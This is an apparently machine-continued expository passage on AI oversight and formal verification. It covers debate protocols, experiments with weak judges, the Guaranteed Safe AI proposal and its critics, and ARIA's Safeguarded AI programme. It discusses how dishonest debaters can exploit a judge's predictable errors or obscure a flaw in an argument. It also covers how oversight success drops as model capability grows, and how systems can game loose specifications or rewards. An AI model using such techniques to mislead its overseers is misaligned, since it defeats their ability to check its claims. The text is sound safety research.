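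The last row draws on two sources. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* also reports that the proof exposed no new flaws. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover the whole library.

None of these theorems is about the behaviour of a learned model. Claude and Gemini wrote the proofs, but the kernels would have accepted the same proofs from anyone. The verification covers only the finished program, so an agent could deliver a verified program and still delete another team's files while working on it.

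### A sorted list and a clean office

Suppose an agent has written a program that sorts lists of numbers. For an input list a and an output list b, the program is correct if

b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and every number occurs in b exactly as often as in a

A supervisor can read this in a few seconds and see that it captures what "sorted" means. The supervisor's task is the same whether the program is 10 lines long or 10,000.

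Now suppose the cleaning robot reports that the tower is clean enough for its owner. An engineer could try to define this as less than a gram of dust per square metre and nothing on the floor, but the robot could comply by throwing away a child's drawing that had fallen off the wall. A more faithful definition refers to the owner directly. Let O(r) be 1 if the owner would accept room r after inspecting it, and 0 otherwise. The claim is then

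for every room r, O(r) = 1

This statement is precise, but no proof assistant can establish it, because nobody has a program that computes O. The only way to learn O(r) is to ask the owner, and there are 1,024 rooms. Theorists call such a function an oracle. The theory of debate is about how few questions to the oracle are enough.

### Proof by conversation

A stronger party can also convince a weaker one by answering questions, without a written proof. Suppose the robot claims that two cleaning fluids smell different, but its owner can't smell any difference. The owner takes both bottles out of sight, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the robot whether they have changed places. If the fluids are identical, the robot can only guess, so its chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

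This is an interactive proof. It is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no cheating prover has more than a small chance of passing off a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited time can check, in this way, any answer that a computer could find using a limited amount of memory, even if the computer would need astronomically long. (In technical terms, both limits are polynomial in the length of the question, and the class of questions is called PSPACE.)

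Shamir's method rewrites the whole computation as algebra, so it doesn't work if one of the steps is "ask the owner". Theorists say that a protocol that can handle such steps relativises. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes this ability as closely related to scalability.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) avoids this problem by adding a second player. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, taking turns to make short statements, and a weaker judge picks the winner. If one debater claims that all 1,024 rooms are clean, the other only has to name one dirty room for the owner to inspect.

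Longer debates can settle more complicated claims. For example, the claim "White can force a win from this position" means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on. Checking every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe. But if two perfect players play one game from there, the judge only needs to know the rules and see who wins. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE. If there is only one debater, who makes a single statement, the judge can settle only questions whose answers have a short proof, as with the factors of 8,051.

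Perfect play is a very strong assumption because the honest debater might need exponentially many steps of computation, and then the theorem doesn't help with any real system. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They assume that people could in principle check the claim by a procedure of T steps, some of which consult human judgement. In simplified form, one debater commits to the result of every step, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step.

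The honest debater then needs to do work roughly proportional to T log T, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the prover in this protocol announces its supporting evidence at the start. The paper also proves an impossibility result for debates that try to keep such evidence from the judge.

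Human judgement is often uncertain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers "yes" only with some probability. Small changes in those probabilities must then have little effect on the final result. If a change of ε in the judgements can shift the result by at most K·ε, the judge has to estimate a disputed probability to within about 1/K, which takes on the order of K² questions.

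### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The honest debater still has to find the wrong step, and a dishonest opponent can make this very hard. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a false claim might be supported by an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which contains a subtle error. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to locate the error, and a random guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

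*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the players different roles. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that one.

In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is

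0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so the conclusion remains doubtful, although the estimator has not found the error. The prover can object that a particular step deserves 100%, but correcting one step by a tenth of a percentage point hardly changes the total.

The same arithmetic can defeat an honest prover. If all 1,000 steps are correct but the estimator gives each one 99.9%, a true claim also ends up at 37%. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on such tiny differences. Without this assumption, an honest estimator can still win against any incorrect argument, but some correct arguments will fail. When the assumption holds, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent.

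### What happened in experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. The debaters, one of them lying about the digit, chose which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

Later experiments used language. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models debate the answer to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Without a debate, language model judges scored 48% and human judges 60%, which is close to guessing. With a debate, they scored 76% and 88%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a simple program checked that the quotations were genuine, so these judges also relied on a small trusted checker.

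The benefit seems to depend on this gap in information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate helped judges who could not see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was merely less capable. This second case is harder and more important for overseeing systems more capable than people.

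Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer grows. When the system was 400 Elo points stronger, a gap that in chess would give the stronger player about 91% of the points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a task of finding hidden backdoors in code. All these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and none of them tests the theorems directly, because no language model plays a debate perfectly.

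### A judge who is wrong about small things

Every theorem about debate assumes that the judge answers the small question at the end correctly, or at least with the probabilities the theorem requires. High average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the owner of the tower wrongly sees dirt in 2% of clean rooms. If all 1,024 rooms are clean, the owner would reject about 20 of them. A dishonest debater who can predict which rooms these are can win every time by naming one.

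If the owner's mistakes are random, taking the majority verdict of three separate inspections reduces the error rate from 2% to about 0.12%. But if the owner always mistakes a certain grey carpet for a dirty one, repeating the inspection doesn't help. Training debaters to win gives them practice in finding such weaknesses, much as an agent that maximises a learned reward tends to find the inputs on which the reward is wrong.

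A debate that ends in a correct verdict can also do harm that the judge was not asked to consider. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that honest debaters who follow all the rules can still disclose information they shouldn't. For instance, the robot might show that it had dusted the desks in the payroll office by describing the documents on them.

Debate and proof can work together where a proof's weak point is its specification. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. One AI system could propose a specification for the sorting program, and another could look for a program that satisfies it but that the user would reject. If the specification required only that the output be in order, the second system could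 present a program that turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. The user could see that this is wrong without reading any Lean.

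## The dispute over guarantees for whole AI systems

A user can reject a weak specification for a sorting program after seeing one wrong output. An AI system that runs a household or a power grid is harder to judge, because its outputs must be judged by their effects. Some researchers want developers to prove, before such a system acts, that its effects will stay within agreed limits. Critics reply that nobody can describe the world well enough for such a proof to mean much.

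### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the most prominent version of the proposal. The group of 17 includes Seshia, Wing and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, including every future effect that matters for safety.
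- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It should express how much risk a society will accept, ideally after public deliberation.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, for the system in that world model.

This is the same question, S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, with a much larger environment E. Most proofs about neural networks relate inputs to outputs, such as an image to a label. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that relate inputs to outcomes, which requires a world model to connect the system's outputs to what happens as a result. If an AI system advises someone to use plenty of water and this causes a short circuit, the advice is an output and the short circuit is an outcome.

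The model represents uncertainty with probabilities where there are enough data. If nobody can justify a probability, it specifies a set of possibilities instead, and the verifier has to cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using such sets for human behaviour, because an accurate model of a person would itself be an AI system of human ability. For example, a model might allow a resident to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, without predicting where the resident will go.

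The world model may still be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is proved safe for n steps, the policy stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a day is about 75%. To reach 99.9%, ε has to be about one in 290 million. Confirming that by observation, at 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 working days without a model error, even if errors at different steps were independent.

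### How much rigour counts

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (0–1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics (4), or a property that holds in every possible world (5) |
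| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges (0–1) | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | Everything that people might want in any situation (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests (0–1) | Automated searches for failures (4–5) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

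The rules behind most shields are at level 3 of the specification scale. Huang's gates for robots, which use an AI model to interpret a written safety policy, are at level 2.

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 is a search that can calculate, after any finite time, how much it has not yet covered. Dalrymple and colleagues don't think a formal proof has to reach level 10, because people can rely on the proof checker instead.

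A developer can also mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors strictly and its users loosely. This flexibility makes the word "guaranteed" hard to interpret. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator gives a firm result about the simulator but may tell us little about the kitchen it imitates.

### One scheme for several kinds of accident

The proposal is attractive partly because the same three components would address most of the accident classes from 2016. For side effects, the specification can limit harm in the world model, even to things the system's task doesn't mention. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids having to list every object the system must not damage, although doing nothing is a poor baseline when it could itself cause harm, for example when a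 robot is holding a heavy box.

Dalrymple and colleagues address reward hacking by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely. A robot told to leave less than a gram of dust per square metre can stop once it meets that limit, whereas one told to leave as little dust as possible always has a reason to do something more extreme. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove Goodhart's law, so the specification may still have to be highly accurate.

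A verifier can also check an exploratory action before the robot tries it. To handle distributional shift, proponents of these guarantees advise developers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will change them, and to monitor whether the world model's assumptions still hold while the system runs. People would oversee the system by reviewing the world model and the specification, and the verifier would check individual actions.

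The drawback is that all these protections depend on the same two documents. If the world model leaves out cats, a robot may shut one in a cupboard while exploring, while tidying or after moving to a new flat, and no part of the scheme will prevent it.

### A household robot

One of the paper's applications is a robot that helps people at home. It cleans rooms, tidies, brings items to people and moves around them safely, and no human may come to harm. The world model covers different layouts and tasks, and limits on what the robot can do. The AI system is a model that handles both images and language and keeps learning.

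"No harm" can't yet be written down as a formal property. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical definitions of harm and of causation but admit that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest looking for stricter conditions that are sufficient for safety. One candidate is that a robot must be standing still whenever a person touches it. This rules out most collisions, but the robot could still bring a toddler a knife and stand still while handing it over.

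The environment can be modelled for this narrower property. Suppose people move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It then needs 1.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers up to 2.6 metres and the robot 0.4, so the robot has to detect people at least 3 metres away.

Few flats allow this distance, because someone can come round a door much closer to the robot. At 0.1 metres per second the robot needs only 1.04 metres, so to be provably safe it would have to pass every doorway at about that speed. A running child would move faster than the model assumes, so the robot would need an even larger margin.

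**Can the proof be computed?** The calculation above is short, and a proof assistant could check it for every combination of speeds in the range. A proof about the image-and-language model is infeasible, so engineers would leave the model unverified and put a shield around it, with a contract for the sensors.

The result is a useful guarantee about collisions. It leaves most of the original specification unproved, including whether the robot cleans anything.

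Another of the paper's applications, translating programs from C into Rust, does far better on all three questions. The specification is that both programs behave the same way, and the world model is little more than a description of permitted inputs and possible attackers. Dalrymple and colleagues still expect difficulties when the two programs have very different structures, but these difficulties are within software and don't involve predicting human behavior, such as what a child will do.

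### Rice's theorem

A common objection to guarantees for whole AI systems comes from computability theory. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a verifier V could always tell whether a robot's program will ever start the mop motor. Take any program P and write a new program Q:

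1. Run P, without moving anything.
2. When P finishes, start the mop motor.

Q starts the motor if and only if P finishes, so V would also solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that uses the algorithm to predict whether the program itself will finish and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

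The theorem therefore rules out a perfect verifier for arbitrary programs, but it allows a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", or one that rejects every program without a valid proof. The second kind rejects some safe programs, including Q whenever P runs forever and nobody has proved that it does, though this may be an acceptable loss when the goal is safety.

Engineers can also design a program so that the proof is easy. Consider a robot that runs this loop:

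1. Let any program at all propose an action.
2. If the action is on the safe list, carry it out. Otherwise, stop.

The robot takes only actions on the list, and the proof doesn't depend on how the program proposing those actions works. If that program never finishes, the robot stays still. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17, gives this answer to critics who cite the halting problem. He wants engineers to build systems for which proofs exist, and doesn't need a method that works on all other software.

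Rice's theorem is hardly relevant to a neural network of fixed size. Each calculation ends after a known number of steps, so a verifier with enough time could settle any question about it. The theorem matters more for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a related proof in June that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST sees the result as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. This advice is compatible with the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also want engineers to be able to check the world model while the system runs.

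### Can anyone model the physical world?

The loop above depends on its safe list being correct, and somebody has to work out which actions in the physical world belong on it. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs can't determine this. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. A prediction also needs initial data about everything that could affect the outcome, and he doubts that anyone could collect it.

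Small errors in such data can grow quickly. Suppose a robot carries a bucket of water, and any error in the water's measured position doubles every half second. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre then exceeds a metre after ten seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only five seconds.

Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists a complete theory of everyday matter. Engineers already use simpler models for fluids, materials and circuits, and some researchers are now writing these models in Lean. He also expects engineers to design physical systems so that they can be verified, as they would with software.

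The argument about physics is arguably less persuasive than the one about design, because critics raised a good counterexample in the exchange that followed, the freezing of water. Someone who knew only the fundamental equations and had never seen water freeze would have little hope of calculating how it freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists combine theory with measurements at the scale that interests them, so gaps in those measurements carry over into their models.

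Dalrymple and colleagues concede Dickson's point about initial data. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't contain. They propose using a cautious model. If the model assumes that the water in the bucket could land anywhere within 2 metres, and the robot stays at least that far from every outlet, nobody needs to predict where the water will land.

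They also have two more general replies. One is that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, so are accurate world models. This may be a fair answer for deliberate takeover, but it helps much less with accidents, because a robot can flood a kitchen without being able to predict anything. Even a system that predicts very well might use a network that nobody can read, and the proof needs a model that people can examine.

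The other reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, but a list of assumptions can only complement tests in a real kitchen, which need no model.

### DNA and the limits of biology

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test software on random inputs. He says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he argues that some of its supporters promise too much.

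He starts with two familiar obstacles to proofs about neural networks, the size of the networks and the rounding in their calculations. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid much of this objection because their scheme can check each plan or program a network produces, without requiring a proof about the network itself.

That makes the world model more important, and Hatfield-Dodds's criticism of it is harder to answer. He argues that the scheme moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

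Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Omohundro and Max Tegmark that, as he describes it, would require each DNA synthesis machine to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans. He estimates that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and predicting the effects of a new molecule could require quantum chemistry far beyond present methods.

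*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* attributes a narrower goal to Omohundro and Tegmark, a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Suppose a government lists dangerous sequences, and the machine must refuse any order within three substitutions of a listed stretch of 100 bases. Each stretch has about 4.4 million such variants. A program can compare an order with the list directly, and a proof can establish that the comparison never misses a variant.

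That proof involves no biology, because the biological knowledge was used to compile the list. A harmful sequence that nobody has listed would therefore pass. Hatfield-Dodds is right about the ambitious version, but the narrow one looks feasible and would still block known threats.

He also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but denies that this could replace work on the safety of AI itself. Explicit programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies will keep using learned systems. Restricting AI to being a tool won't last either, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer automatically.

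Omohundro's aims are closer to this position than the dispute suggests. When another critic asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was concentrating on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. Trusted systems could then use designs from an untrusted AI once they had checked the proofs that came with them. He concedes that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, that people could die during the transition, and that an AI system operating outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

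Protecting infrastructure also answers an objection about software. An agent might send a series of ordinary requests to another party's database server and trigger an unknown bug. To prove in advance that the agent will never do this, a verifier would need the code of every system the agent might contact. The server's owner, however, already has the server's code and can try to prove that no request will trigger such a bug. Such a proof would protect that server from all agents, including malicious ones, but would not protect servers whose owners have not done the same.

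### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical attempt to build guarantees of this kind is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple designed the programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act in a critical setting only with a mathematical guarantee. One group of teams would develop languages for world models and proofs, another would train AI to use them, and a third would try the results in industry. ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory alone. One application project at Oxford set out to use the model checker PRISM to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that manages business processes (University of Oxford, 2025).

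In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without a special project. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have rejected every applicant.

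ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. But companies had meanwhile released models with dangerous uses, and ARIA says this falsified the hypothesis that they might not release such models. By May 2026 Nora Ammann, another of the 17, had succeeded Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

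Ammann also attributes the change to politics, saying that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and let people review them. It still lists energy grids, medical devices and scientific models as later applications.

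Ammann therefore responds to the modelling objection by proposing to start where modelling is easiest. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects covers only attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". ARIA argues that the possible routes for such attacks are bounded, unlike the ways a robot might cause harm in a kitchen. The argument does not cover attacks that involve tricking or bribing employees, or physically tampering with hardware.

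ARIA has since given eight projects a total of £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Ammann planned for teams to work in eight-week sprints, with independent attackers testing the output of each. ARIA accepts further proposals on a rolling basis.

These projects are too recent to have settled much. Earlier work has produced foundations and some industrial groundwork. For example, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. The gatekeeper itself remains untested. ARIA abandoned it because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the decision does not show whether the mathematics would have worked.

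### What specialists consider tractable

Specialists seem more confident about verifying parts of the technology around AI than about verifying whole AI systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that would protect AI models from theft by foreign governments by combining strict separation between systems, one-way data links, and formal methods. RAND considers this possible with proven technology. The proofs would apply to the data center's computers, so a model could still give dangerous advice even if the data center were perfectly secure.

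Broader surveys provide weaker evidence. In 2025 IAPS's *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security, though each person rated only some of them. All but one gave at least one area a score of 4.0 or more on both counts. This is encouraging for the field, but a single area was enough to meet that standard, and it need not involve proof.

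Like the 2026 edition, the 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, which Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and Wilfred coordinated, treats verification as one of the main stages of development. A separate part covers monitoring and intervention after development, so the contributors evidently didn't expect verification alone to be enough. The report is also not a fully independent endorsement of the guaranteed-safe approach, because Tegmark, Bengio and Stuart Russell helped to plan it and are also among the 17.

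### What cheaper proofs have changed

In 2024 a critic could still say that the proofs themselves would cost too much. Ammann agrees that this was true in the past. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter to the Society for Technological Advancement, she argues that nobody could protect a power grid at the pace of the seL4 project.

This objection is now much weaker for software. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has gone well beyond that. In 2025, off-the-shelf models could write verified programs for 82% of the specifications in a large benchmark in one proof language, but only 27% in another. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the later work on 123 libraries as a sign that verification is no longer too expensive for almost everyone.

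Cheap proofs help most where the specification is short. Ammann's letter mentions a version of the compression library zlib for which AI proved, in effect, that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every file x. One line captures the property that users care about most, and it requires no knowledge of the world outside the computer. Even so, a program that left every file at its original size would satisfy it.

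Ammann concedes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for real systems "remains genuinely hard". In *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the verification company Galois, Dodds (2025) distinguishes things that are difficult from things that are merely expensive. Finding a proof about a known program now looks merely expensive, but describing a home or a human body still looks difficult.

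AI may also make some of that work easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, criticise specifications and find cases where two specifications conflict. However, a proof checker cannot detect that a model is false. An AI system could write a hundred models of a kitchen in an afternoon, but someone would still have to measure how far a robot slides on the kitchen's wet tiles.
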